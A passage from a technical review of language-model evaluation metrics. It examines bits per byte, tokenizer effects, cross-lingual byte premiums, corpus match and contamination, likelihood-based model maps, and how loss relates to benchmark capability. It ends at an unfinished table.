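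Tao and colleagues justified the loss by reporting that it had a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their models. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 data points off the published graph and labelled each with its model's size, from 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary. Larger models do better on both metrics, which alone produces a high correlation. But the loss is meant for comparing vocabularies at a fixed model size, and within single sizes the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When Schaeffer and Koyejo subtracted each size's average from both metrics, the overall correlation was 0.057.

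The choice of metric would have changed the conclusion about which vocabulary size is best. At every model size, bits per character was lowest with the largest vocabulary Tao and colleagues used, 96,256 tokens. The unigram-normalized loss was lowest with a vocabulary between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, depending on the model size.

Tao and colleagues also tested their prediction directly. A model with their predicted vocabulary of 35,000 tokens beat one with 32,000 by 0.6 percentage points on average over seven benchmarks. This is weak support, because they trained only one model with each vocabulary and their formula predicts almost no difference in loss between the two. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a units error in the code that fitted the formula. The corrected formula predicts that the best vocabulary is about 20,000 tokens and that 35,000 is slightly worse than 32,000.

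### Models that have learned nothing

Many researchers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. For instance, Meister (2026) calls it "a tokenizer-agnostic version of perplexity" in *TokEval*. Schaeffer and Koyejo tested this on the untrained models from the first section, which assign equal probability to every token in their vocabulary. If the description were right, these models should all get the same bits per byte.

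For a vocabulary of V tokens, every token costs log₂ V bits, so

bits per byte of an untrained model = tokens per byte × log₂ V.

A larger vocabulary makes each token cost more but reduces the number of tokens. These effects would have to cancel for the models to tie, and they don't. Schaeffer and Koyejo trained byte-pair encoding on 10 gigabytes of English web text and computed the score on held-out text at every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million. Three points on the curve show the pattern (the figures for bytes per token follow from the other two columns):

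| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

The minimum is at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Beyond that, new tokens are too rare to shorten the text enough to offset the higher loss per token. The minimum depends on the text. It was at 504 tokens for Hindi, about 8,300 for computer code and about 117,000 for Russian, and Chinese had no minimum up to a million.

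The tokenization algorithm also matters. SuperBPE is a variant of byte-pair encoding whose tokens can span several words. Two published tokenizers with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, one ordinary and one SuperBPE, gave losses on the English text that differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

With common ways of setting the initial weights, real models start out with nearly uniform predictions. In one example that Schaeffer and Koyejo work out, random weights add about 0.0045 bits per token to a loss of 15.

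The differences between the untrained models come from the tokenizers. Byte-pair encoding makes common strings into single tokens, so a uniform distribution over the vocabulary gives common text a higher probability than random bytes. A tokenizer that learns nothing from data doesn't give common text this advantage. If it cuts text into blocks of k bytes, the vocabulary has 256^k tokens and each token takes 8k bits, which is 8 bits per byte for every k.

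### Three properties that no metric can combine

Schaeffer and Koyejo then prove that replacing bits per byte with a better metric can't solve the problem. They consider three properties that one might want:

- **Truth scores best.** With a given tokenizer, a model that gives every text its true probability gets a better expected score than any other model.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models assign identical probabilities to all texts, their scores are equal, even when their tokenizers cut the texts differently.
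- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same expected score under every tokenizer, whatever the text.

The theorem states that no metric has all three if the untrained models of two tokenizers can give the same text different probabilities. The proof uses a hypothetical case in which all text comes from the untrained model with tokenizer 1, so that model's probabilities are exactly correct.

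1. Build another model on tokenizer 1 that gives every text the probability it has under the untrained model with tokenizer 2. Such a copy exists if tokenizer 1 loses no information, because next-token probabilities can then express any distribution over texts.
2. If truth scores best, the untrained model with tokenizer 1 beats the copy.
3. If the same predictions get the same score, the copy ties with the untrained model with tokenizer 2.
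4. The untrained model with tokenizer 1 therefore beats the untrained model with tokenizer 2, so untrained models don't tie.

The formal version covers texts of one fixed length and rescales each untrained model so that its probabilities for the canonical tokenizations of those texts add up to 1. It also allows models of any size, since a small network might be unable to represent the copy. These conditions limit what the theorem strictly covers, but the conflict is easy to see without them. If a metric depends only on predictions and gives better scores to more accurate ones, it will score some untrained models better than others, because some predict better.

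Each metric gives up something different:

| Metric | Truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No | How many bits does each token cost? |
| Bits per byte | Yes | Yes | No | Which model and tokenizer together encode the text in fewer bits? |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's | Yes | No | Yes | How far has the model moved from its starting point? |
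| Unigram-normalized loss | Yes | No | Yes, if "untrained" means the unigram model | How much does each token gain over the unigram model? |

### What bits per byte measures correctly

The missing tie is a fault only if the score is supposed to describe the model without its tokenizer. With an arithmetic coder, the untrained model with a 24,114-token vocabulary would compress English web text to about 40% of its size. Its tokenizer contains a list of common English strings, which helps predict English. Bits per byte includes this benefit because it scores the tokenizer and the model as one predictor. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that the metric measures the combined predictor well.

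Bits per byte is therefore the right choice for ranking two finished models by how well they predict a text. Of the three properties, a tie between untrained models matters least here, since nobody uses an untrained model to predict anything. Giving up "same predictions, same score" would be worse, because models that predict every text equally well could then get different scores.

Bits per byte is less suitable for comparing model architectures or training methods, because part of the difference may come from the tokenizers. The untrained models show that this part can be large at the start of training, but not how much of it remains at the end. Probably much less remains, since a well-trained model learns which strings are common whatever its tokenizer. The safest solution is still to use one tokenizer for all the models, as *Paloma* advises.

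Changing a model's tokenizer changes other things too. Meister trained models with the same 24 layers on the same documents. According to Schaeffer and Koyejo, the models' parameter counts still ranged from 0.98 to 1.60 billion, because larger vocabularies need larger embedding tables, and the documents came to between 9.0 and 10.5 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer. A difference in bits per byte between two of these models is a real difference in prediction, but it has several possible causes. It is also weak evidence of which model does better on tasks.

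### Counting the bytes

The divisor for bits per byte should be the number of bytes in the original text, encoded in UTF-8, and it should be the same for both models. Some tokenizers change the text before splitting it, for example by dropping a space or replacing one form of an accented letter with another. The letter "é" takes two bytes as a single symbol but three as an "e" followed by a separate accent. If each evaluation counts the bytes its own tokenizer returns, the divisor depends on the tokenizer again. A tokenizer that discards information also gives its model an easier text to predict. Meister's software checks for such changes by encoding a text, decoding it and comparing the result with the original.

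Bytes and characters are easy to confuse in English, where most characters take one byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that several published results on enwik8, a standard Wikipedia test file, are labeled "bits per character" but are in bits per byte. In Russian the mistake would nearly double or halve a score, because each Cyrillic letter takes two bytes.

Truncation can cause larger errors. Suppose the evaluation software keeps only the first 200 tokens of each document. Model B's tokens cover all 1,000 bytes of the example text, and its code length is 700 bits. Model A's tokens cover only 800 bytes, and its code length is 600 bits if its loss stays at 3.0 bits per token. Dividing both code lengths by the full 1,000 bytes gives 0.60 bits per byte for A and 0.70 for B, which reverses the true order. Dividing A's 600 bits by the 800 bytes it scored gives the correct 0.75, but the two models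 are still evaluated on different amounts of the document. It is better to truncate the text to a fixed number of bytes before tokenizing it.

Bits per byte also can't correct for unequal context. A 2,048-token window covers about 8,200 bytes for model A and about 10,200 for model B. Comparing the models under equal conditions requires windows that cover the same number of bytes, or documents short enough to fit into both.

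Finally, there are two ways to average bits per byte over documents. One divides the total bits by the total bytes. The other calculates bits per byte for each document and averages the results, which gives a short document as much weight as a long one. For a document of 10,000 bytes at 0.7 bits per byte and another of 100 bytes at 2.0, the first method gives 0.71 and the second 1.35. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that when documents differ in length, the second method also breaks the rule that the true distribution gets the best expected score. A model can improve its expected score by giving short texts more than their true probability, which the first method avoids.

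### A byte is a different amount of text in each language

All of this assumes that the models score the same text. People also use bits per byte to compare how well a model does in English and in Russian, where the texts differ. UTF-8 uses one byte for an unaccented English letter, two for a Russian or Arabic letter and three for most Chinese characters. Languages also differ in how many characters they need to express the same thing.

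Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, define a language's byte premium as the number of bytes it needs for a given content, divided by the number English needs. An earlier paper, *A Bit of a Problem* (2024), measured the premiums on translated text. The last column below shows how they affect a score. It assumes that a model needs the same number of bits for a sentence in every language, and that the English sentence scores 1.00 bits per byte:

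| Language | Byte premium | Bits per byte at equal code length |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Japanese | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| Arabic | 1.47 | 0.68 |
| Russian | 1.82 | 0.55 |
| Bengali | 2.43 | 0.41 |
| Georgian | 4.34 | 0.23 |

The model would appear four times as good at Georgian as at English, although it uses exactly the same number of bits for both. The premiums are approximate and depend on the translations. For Shan, a language of Myanmar, *A Bit of a Problem* gives 2.82, while Arnett and colleagues cite 3.94.

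*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested how much this distorts real comparisons, using 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of each other, so no language had richer content than another. Across the ten languages, bits per byte had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the number of bytes in the test text, so models seemed better for languages that used more bytes. The correlation was −0.81 between bits per character and the number of characters, and −0.93 between perplexity and the number of tokens.

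The same paper gives a striking example with GPT-2, whose training text was almost entirely English. It scored the model on the same sentences in four languages:

| Language | Perplexity | Code length per sentence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 |

GPT-2 scores best on Russian by perplexity, but on a test of Russian grammar it chose the correct sentence only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Its vocabulary has few Russian words, so its tokenizer breaks Russian into very small pieces, about 110 tokens per sentence compared with 25 in English. Each piece is fairly easy to predict, and averaging over so many of them makes the perplexity low.

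*Apples to Apples?* therefore recommends the total code length per sentence, measured on translations of the same sentences. This divides by units of meaning instead of units of writing. In the 50 models, this metric had no significant correlation with the number of bytes, characters or tokens. With only ten languages, a moderate correlation could have gone undetected (the one with characters was −0.38), but the contrast with the other metrics is large. Meister similarly recommends dividing by the number of lines when each line of a translated text has the same content in every language. Other researchers divide the code length in every language by the number of characters in the English version. On a fixed set of sentences, this only changes the units, because the divisor is the same for all languages.

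Whether translations are equivalent is disputed. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (Poelman and de Lhoneux, 2026) compared about 2,000 English news sentences with four German versions of each: two translations, and a paraphrase of each translation that changed the wording as much as possible. For 47% of the sentences, the English loss per token fell between the lowest and highest German values, so the choice of German version determined which language looked easier.

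German was easier than English on average in all four original sets. Poelman and de Lhoneux then sorted the versions of each sentence by loss, making one set from the easiest versions and another from the hardest. German was easier than English in the first set (5.89 against 6.91) and harder in the second (7.23). Wording can therefore reverse the result, although no ordinary test set would contain only the easiest or only the hardest wording of every sentence.

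*Apples to Apples?* repeated the experiment with the two translations but left out the paraphrases, because a free paraphrase can carry different information. English had a shorter total code length than German even when the German set contained only the easier translation of each sentence. The ranking was unstable for samples of up to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. Bits per byte was just as stable but gave a different ranking, so stability alone doesn't show that a metric is right. The stronger evidence for total code length is its weak relation to text length, along with results such as GPT-2's, where the right answer is known in advance.

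Total code length still doesn't separate a model's skill from the predictability of the language. The entropy cancels only when both losses are for the same source. English and German sentences are different sources, even when they mean the same thing. If a model needs 10 more bits for the German sentence, it may have learned German less well, or German writers may have more ways to express the same idea. *Apples to Apples?* acknowledges this and argues that a bias from real differences between languages is better than one from the way computers store letters.

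Comparing two models within each language avoids the problem, because the entropy cancels when we subtract one model's loss from the other's. If one model needs 12 fewer bits per sentence than another in English and 30 fewer in Russian, its advantage is larger in Russian, as long as the sentences are translations of each other.

A test set that mixes languages can still rank two models, because both models' losses are divided by the same number of bytes. But the score depends on the mixture. Suppose a model encodes a 100-byte English sentence and its Georgian translation in 100 bits each. The English sentence alone scores 1.00 bits per byte, but the two together score 0.37, because the Georgian text takes more than four times as many bytes. A developer could lower a published score this much by adding Georgian to the test set, without changing the model.

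## How much of a difference in loss comes from the training corpus?

Bits per byte puts two models on the same scale, but a model predicts a text better when its training corpus contained a lot of similar text. The choice of test text can therefore decide which model wins. Suppose model A scores 0.5 bits per byte on code and 0.9 on prose, while model B scores 0.6 on code and 0.8 on prose:

| Share of code in the test set | Model A | Model B | Better model |
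|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.66 | A |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.74 | B |

All three results are correct, because each mix of code and prose is a different source of text.

### Six models that differ only in their corpus

*Paloma*, first posted in 2023, shows how much the training corpus can affect loss. The benchmark covers 546 domains from 16 sources, including Reddit forums, programming languages and academic fields. Its developers trained six one-billion-parameter models on about 150 billion tokens each, changing only the corpus. Three of the corpora (C4, mC4-en and Falcon RefinedWeb) came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other three (Dolma, The Pile and RedPajama) also included curated sources such as academic papers and code.

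All six models used the same vocabulary. Before training, the developers removed every document that shared a paragraph of at least 13 words with the test data. This removed between 0.002% and 2.8% of the documents, depending on the corpus. The filter catches only exact copies, and the developers didn't apply it to test sets of code, where short lines often repeat.

The model trained on C4 reached a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers from arXiv. Spreading probability evenly over its vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have given a much lower perplexity. The arXiv files contain a lot of LaTeX, the markup used for formulas, and C4's filters had probably removed most such text. Between 20 and 150 billion training tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains and the mC4-en model on 43, while the other four models together got worse in only six cases.

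The three Common Crawl models also had the worst overall perplexities, but this result depends partly on the mix of domains in the test set. *Paloma* takes about 100,000 tokens from most domains, and most of those domains come from outside Common Crawl. A test set made up mainly of web pages would have favoured these models more.

Some text is harder to predict than other text, so a high loss on one domain isn't enough to show a gap in a model's corpus. On three collections of posts from fringe forums, perplexity varied mostly with document length, since short posts provide little context. Comparing several models on the same domain gives stronger evidence of a gap.

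### Separating the corpus from the size of the model

Larger models usually have a lower loss on every kind of text. To separate this from the effect of the corpus, researchers plot a model's loss on one text against its loss on another. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, found that the points follow a simple curve:

loss on text y ≈ K × (loss on text x − Eₓ)^κ + E_y.

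Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses that a model trained on the given corpus can reach on the two texts, and K and κ are fitted to the data.

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested what changes the curve, using more than 6,000 training checkpoints. Models trained on the same corpus stayed on nearly the same curve when their size, context length or optimizer settings changed. Changing the architecture or tokenizer also made little difference, with one exception that the researchers couldn't fully explain. Changing the corpus moved the models to a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly.

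If two models lie on the same rising curve, the one with the lower loss on text x also has the lower loss on text y. So when two models rank differently on the two texts, the most likely cause is a difference in their training corpora. The models trained for this study were small, so the evidence is weaker for the largest current models.

If one model has a lower loss than another on every text, the difference is harder to explain. It could come from a larger model or longer training, but a better corpus can also lower the loss on many kinds of text at once.

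Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, provide a recent example of models trading places. They scored 80 base models on 14 categories of text published in July 2026. Their metric is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, which becomes bits per byte when multiplied by 0.08. The table compares two models of similar size, one from the Marin project and one from Alibaba's Qwen series:

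| Text | marin-32b-base (bits per byte) | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| English fiction | 0.758 | 0.786 |
| Non-English encyclopedia | 0.770 | 0.606 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.506 | 0.472 |
| C++ code | 0.330 | 0.273 |
| Average of all 14 categories | 0.550 | 0.522 |

Qwen has the better average, but ten of the 14 categories are scientific papers or code. On a test set of only news and C++, the two models would tie if C++ made up about 46% of the bytes. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* shows the same reversal on another batch of text, by about 0.05 bits per byte in each direction. The models also differ in architecture, so this comparison is less controlled than *Paloma*'s.

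Across all 80 models, a curve based only on model size accounts for 91.5% of the variation in overall compression. It accounts for only 59% of the variation on non-English encyclopedia articles, probably because developers train on very different amounts of non-English text. After subtracting the general trend, Tan and colleagues found that models that did unusually well on scientific papers also tended to do so on code (correlation 0.84), and the same was true of news and fiction (0.81). The correlation between code and news was almost exactly zero.

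A single average hides these differences, and how much weight to give code is disputed in proposals for a shared limit on pretraining loss. Marin's gap reports need no weight because they list the difference between two models separately for each slice, a named set of documents of one kind. For models A and B above, the report would show a gap of −0.1 bits per byte on code and +0.1 on prose. By default, the software scores up to 256 documents per slice and 32 KiB of each, and it lists the documents with the worst results. Marin advises checking where surprising documents came from before drawing conclusions, because a model may have seen them in training.

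### Test text that was in the corpus

A test set is contaminated for a model if some of its text was in the model's training corpus. The model may have memorized that text, which lowers its loss without making it better at predicting new text. If a model has memorized 7% of a test set and encodes that part in 0.05 bits per byte instead of 0.80, its average loss falls by about 0.05 bits per byte, which is as large as Marin's lead over Qwen on news.

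Contamination is different from corpus match. Training on a lot of C++ helps a model predict new C++ programs, whereas memorizing one program helps mainly with that program and its copies. It is hard to tell from a low loss which is responsible. Whether likelihoods can reveal that a particular text was in a corpus is a separate problem.

Loss also depends on when the text was written. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested models on monthly versions of 500 Wikipedia articles and on BBC news, both from 2017 to 2023. It compared Meta's first LLaMA models, whose training data ended around 2020, with Llama 2, whose data ended in September 2022. Both compressed text from before 2020 about equally well. On later text, the first LLaMA models quickly got worse. On news, Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff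 and then also declined sharply.

Some of this decline may occur because the model memorized some of the earlier text. But later text also contains new names and events, which are harder to predict even for a model that memorized nothing.

Testing on text written after every model's cutoff removes most contamination, which is why Tan and colleagues collect new text for each round. They also cut each sample to fit within 3,584 tokens under eight different tokenizers, so every model scores the same text. But fresh text leaves several problems unsolved:

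- Developers don't always publish exact cutoff dates, and a newly published document may contain older text that was already in a corpus.
- The test set ages as new models train on it, so it needs regular replacement.
- A model with a later cutoff knows more of the recent names and events, which gives it an advantage over an older one.
- New C++ still resembles old C++, so corpus match remains. Marin and Qwen trade places even though all the test text is new.

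### Why Patel and Han used task scores

Corpus match is a particular problem in experiments that test the corpus itself. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) studied how much of the progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2025 came from better data and how much from better model designs and training methods. They took a public corpus and a published training recipe from each year and trained small models using combinations of the two.

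Patel and Han ruled out comparing losses on a fixed dataset because the models had learned from different corpora. For example, the 2019 corpus contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the 2025 corpus came from a much wider collection that a trained classifier had filtered. A test set similar to either corpus would favour the models trained on that corpus. Patel and Han instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They repeated training runs with different random seeds because these scores were noisier than loss. At their largest compute budget, 10^19 arithmetic operations, they estimated that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient.

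However, task scores don't completely remove the effect of corpus match. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured how many bits per word it takes to encode a benchmark using only the word frequencies of a training corpus. A lower number means the corpus and the benchmark use more similar words. They trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on three corpora. On all eight benchmarks they compared, the corpus with the lower number gave the higher accuracy.

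The three corpora also differed in quality, so Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment within a single corpus. They kept the documents whose words best matched seven target tasks and trained every model on the same number of tokens. Average accuracy on the target tasks rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of improvement in the match, while accuracy on four other tasks showed no trend. Some of the twelvefold gain from data that Patel and Han found could therefore come from corpora becoming more like the benchmarks. Using several benchmarks reduces this risk only if they don't all resemble the same kind of text.

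### Mapping models by their likelihoods

Differences between corpora can also be useful, because they leave a pattern in the models' likelihoods that shows which models are related. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama et al., 2025) scored 1,018 models on the same 10,000 short texts from The Pile. A model's log-likelihood vector lists its log-likelihood for each text.

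The method subtracts each model's average from its own list, which removes the general level of its loss. It then subtracts each text's average over all models, which removes the difficulty of the text. The remaining numbers show which texts a model predicts unusually well or badly. The squared distance between two such lists, divided by the number of texts, estimates twice the KL divergence between the models. Equivalently,

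KL(i‖j) ≈ ½ × the variance, across texts, of log pᵢ(x) − log pⱼ(x).

To see where the variance comes from, let d be the difference inside the formula. For texts generated by model i, the average of d is the KL divergence, and the average of e^(−d) is 1 because model j's probabilities add up to 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is about 1 − d + d²/2, so the average of d must be about half the average of d², which is nearly half the variance.

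The approximation assumes that both models are close to the source of the texts, and it can be badly wrong when their corpora differ. Suppose the test set for models A and B consists of 1,000-byte texts, half code and half prose, and the difference d is 100 bits in A's favour on every code text and 100 bits in B's favour on every prose text. With d in nats, half its variance is about 2,400, which gives an estimated divergence of roughly 3.5 bits per byte. Yet B encodes human-written code and prose in less than 1 bit per byte in total, so it is unlikely to need 3.5 extra bits per byte for similar text written by A. The estimate also depends on the length of the texts. If they were twice as long and the gap per byte stayed the same, the estimated divergence per byte would double.

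Oyama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between their squared distances and a second estimate based on individual tokens. This supports using the distances to rank models by closeness, but it doesn't confirm the absolute size of the distances. The same caution applies to the divergences in bits per byte that Kishino and colleagues estimated with the same method.

Small distances often indicate shared ancestry. Nine of the ten nearest neighbours of Meta's Llama 3 8B have "Llama 3" in their names, and the closest, another upload of the same model, has a distance of almost zero. Similar training data can also make models closer. The ten nearest neighbours of CodeGemma 2B, Google's coding model, are all coding models from other developers, although none is very close. Models trained separately on the same data are also close together, so a small distance doesn't prove that one model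 descends from another.

The average log-likelihoods that the method subtracts were higher for models trained on The Pile than their benchmark scores would suggest. Contamination, corpus match or both could explain this. A later paper, *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026), uses average log-likelihoods for each domain to choose a training mix that brings one model closer to another.

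### How post-training changes the loss on ordinary text

Post-training also moves a model away from its original corpus. Oyama and colleagues found a distance of 0.36 bits per byte between DeepSeek's 7B base model and its chat version, which is about usual for a model and its fine-tuned version. The distance varies widely, and one fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B is only 0.01 from the original. For comparison, Kishino and colleagues found that reducing a model's weights to 8 bits each moved it by a median of 0.44.

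These distances don't measure how much post-training raises or lowers the average loss, because the method subtracts each model's average first. If a chat model's loss were exactly 20 bits higher than its base model's on every text, the distance between them would be zero. Measuring the change in loss requires the original log-likelihoods of both versions on the same text.

Comparing one developer's base model with another's chat model therefore mixes the effect of post-training with differences in corpus and size. Tan and colleagues avoid this by testing only base models. The format of the test text can cause a similar problem in the other direction. Marin warns that base models are sensitive to labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:". For post-trained models, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) instead compares the probabilities of responses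 to prompts, which is closer to how people use these models.

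## Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Loss measures how well a model predicts text, but most people who compare models want to know which one answers questions or writes code better. Strong evidence from 2024 suggested that base models with lower loss also tend to do better on such tasks. Since then, tokenizer experiments and results from reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, have shown where this link weakens.

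### The evidence from 2024

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* compared the bits per character of 31 public base models with their scores on 12 benchmarks. It used three kinds of recent text, each about 100 million characters or more, and paired each with benchmarks in the same area: web pages with knowledge and common sense, Python code with programming, and mathematics papers with mathematical problems.

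Across all three areas, the correlation between a model's average loss and its average score was −0.93. A straight line predicted the average score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. These 31 models had different tokenizers and training corpora, whereas earlier studies had found such a link among checkpoints of one model or models of one series, which share both.

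In the paper, the link between loss and benchmark scores depended on the text used to measure loss. Scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, had a correlation of −0.93 with loss on textbooks and −0.89 with loss on web pages. Correlations were much weaker between mathematics benchmarks and loss on web pages, and between knowledge benchmarks and loss on code.

Some models scored better than their loss predicted. Three Qwen models did so in mathematics, but they gave some benchmark questions such high probabilities that the questions were probably in their training data, so the paper left these models out of the fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored well above the prediction on two programming benchmarks. The paper suggests that their training data included material similar to the tests, though there was no reliable way to check. If the paper is right about the training data, training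 aimed at a task can raise scores by more than the drop in loss would suggest.

In a later study of code, *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) also found that coding ability rises as loss falls, but along a logarithmic curve rather than a straight line. They first gave the models a light, standard round of training to make the comparison fair, then measured bits per character on unseen code from GitHub. On a logarithmic curve, going from 0.8 to 0.4 bits per character raises the score as much as going from 0.4 to 0.2, so the same reduction in bits raises the score more for a model that already predicts well. Over a narrow range of losses, such a curve looks almost straight, which may explain why the two studies found different relations.

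The 2024 sample mixed small and large models, so its high correlation shows that loss distinguishes weak models from strong ones. It is much weaker evidence that loss distinguishes between two models of the same size.

### Models that differ in their tokenizer

Schaeffer and Koyejo tested the link between loss and capability among similar models, which Meister had trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. They measured bits per byte on each benchmark's own text, usually the problem followed by a correct answer, to match the task as closely as possible.

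| Benchmark | Task | Correlation of bits per byte with score |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Recognizing the grammatical sentence in a pair | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | Solving school mathematics problems | −0.30 |

If a lower loss reliably meant a better score, these correlations would be close to −1. Even the strongest, −0.30, accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. The 95% intervals for BLiMP (−0.27 to +0.31) and MBPP both include zero.

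Random variation between training runs partly explains the weak correlations. Scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much across tokenizers as they did across runs. If these are ratios of standard deviations, even a perfect measure of capability would have a correlation of only about 0.55 with the noisiest score and 0.91 with the least noisy. But BLiMP had the least noisy score and the weakest correlation, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

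These models are also small and trained on only about 10 billion tokens each, and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* warned that its results might hold only for well-trained models. Still, Schaeffer and Koyejo cite six studies, including Meister's, in which bits per byte and task scores disagreed.

Meister found that statistical properties of a tokenizer, such as how evenly it uses its vocabulary, predicted bits per byte, with rank correlations of up to 0.80. Task accuracy was instead related to how the tokenizer handled digits and line breaks. Splitting numbers awkwardly could make arithmetic much harder while barely changing the average loss, because most text contains few numbers.

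### Format, decision and rendering

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain part of the disagreement by splitting the code length of a correct answer into three terms. Take a multiple-choice question with prompt x. Let F be the event that the model responds with one of the options at all, c\* the correct option, and y\* the exact string that the benchmark uses as the correct answer. Writing y\* means choosing c\*, and choosing c\* means responding with one of the options. The chain rule therefore gives

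p(y\* given x) = p(F given x) × p(c\* given F and x) × p(y\* given c\*, F and x).

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

code length of y\* = format term + decision term + rendering term.

The format term measures how unlikely the model is to answer with one of the options, the decision term measures how unlikely it is to choose the correct one, and the rendering term measures how unlikely it is to use the exact wording.

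Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", the options are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, and the reference answer is the single word "Canberra". Three models X, Y and Z behave as follows:

- X gives one of the three options half the time. When it does, it chooses Canberra with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. It writes "Canberra" or "It is Canberra" equally often.
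- Y behaves like X, but gives one of the options only 1/16 of the time and otherwise writes something else.
- Z always gives one of the options, in a single word. It chooses Sydney with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4.

| Model | Format (bits) | Decision (bits) | Rendering (bits) | Total (bits) | Most probable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Canberra |
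| Y | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Canberra |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Sydney |

Z has the shortest code for the correct answer, but it is the only model that gets the question wrong. Y's code is twice as long as X's, although both models answer the question equally well.

Evaluation software usually scores such a question by computing the probability of one string for each option and choosing the most probable one. With one string per option, the rendering term is zero. Every option's probability contains the same factor, p(F given x), so the format term can't change which option is most probable. Accuracy therefore depends only on the probabilities that determine the decision term.

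Even a model with a smaller decision term can be less accurate. On a question with four options, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 0.30 is right if each of the others has less than that. A model that gives the correct option 0.45 has a smaller decision term, but it is wrong if another option has 0.50.

A programming or math problem can have many correct answer strings, and nobody can add up all their probabilities, so the split can be computed exactly only for multiple-choice questions. The rendering term still affects the loss, because a model that assigns more probability to a different correct program than to the reference program has a higher loss on the reference.

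Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that a score on exact text must depend on wording if only the true distribution can get the best expected score. If two models produce a correct program equally often but divide that probability differently among the possible programs, a score that ignores wording rates them equally. But if one of them matches the true distribution exactly, a score that meets the condition must give it a better expected score than the other.

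### What changes with the tokenizer

Schaeffer and Koyejo then measured which terms vary in practice, using 49 released models. Meister's project supplied 33 of them, which used 24 tokenizers. The other 16 came from TokSuite, a set of models that use 14 existing tokenizers and were all trained on the same number of tokens. Each model answered four multiple-choice benchmarks in two ways, by letter and by the text of the answer, which made sixteen comparisons across the two sets of models.

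For each comparison, they estimated how much the decision term changes when bits per byte changes by one. A result of 0.2 would mean that 20% of a typical difference in loss comes from the decision and 80% from the format. The result was below one half in all sixteen comparisons, and ranged from 0.03 to 0.46 when the models answered with text. The uncertainty interval extended above one half only for the text version of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence endings.

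The eight comparisons with letters are weaker evidence than those with answer text, because all the models were guessing at random on them and the decision term could vary little between tokenizers. On the letter version of MMLU, that term made up 83% of the loss in TokSuite and 75% in Meister's models, but almost none of the difference in loss between tokenizers. The comparisons with answer text also show that most of the difference in loss has no effect on accuracy.

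Schaeffer and Koyejo conjecture that compression tracks intelligence only for models close to the true distribution of text. For models further from it, they argue, intelligence means telling a correct answer from plausible wrong ones. The results from the 49 models are consistent with this conjecture but can't settle it, because all of the models are far from the true distribution.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

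Differences in post-training can weaken the link between loss and capability much more. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

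OpenAI's models provide an example. Their published losses are log-perplexities on a fixed set of the company's own code, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, explain. Kaplan set them beside scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index. The original, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives these figures:

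| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
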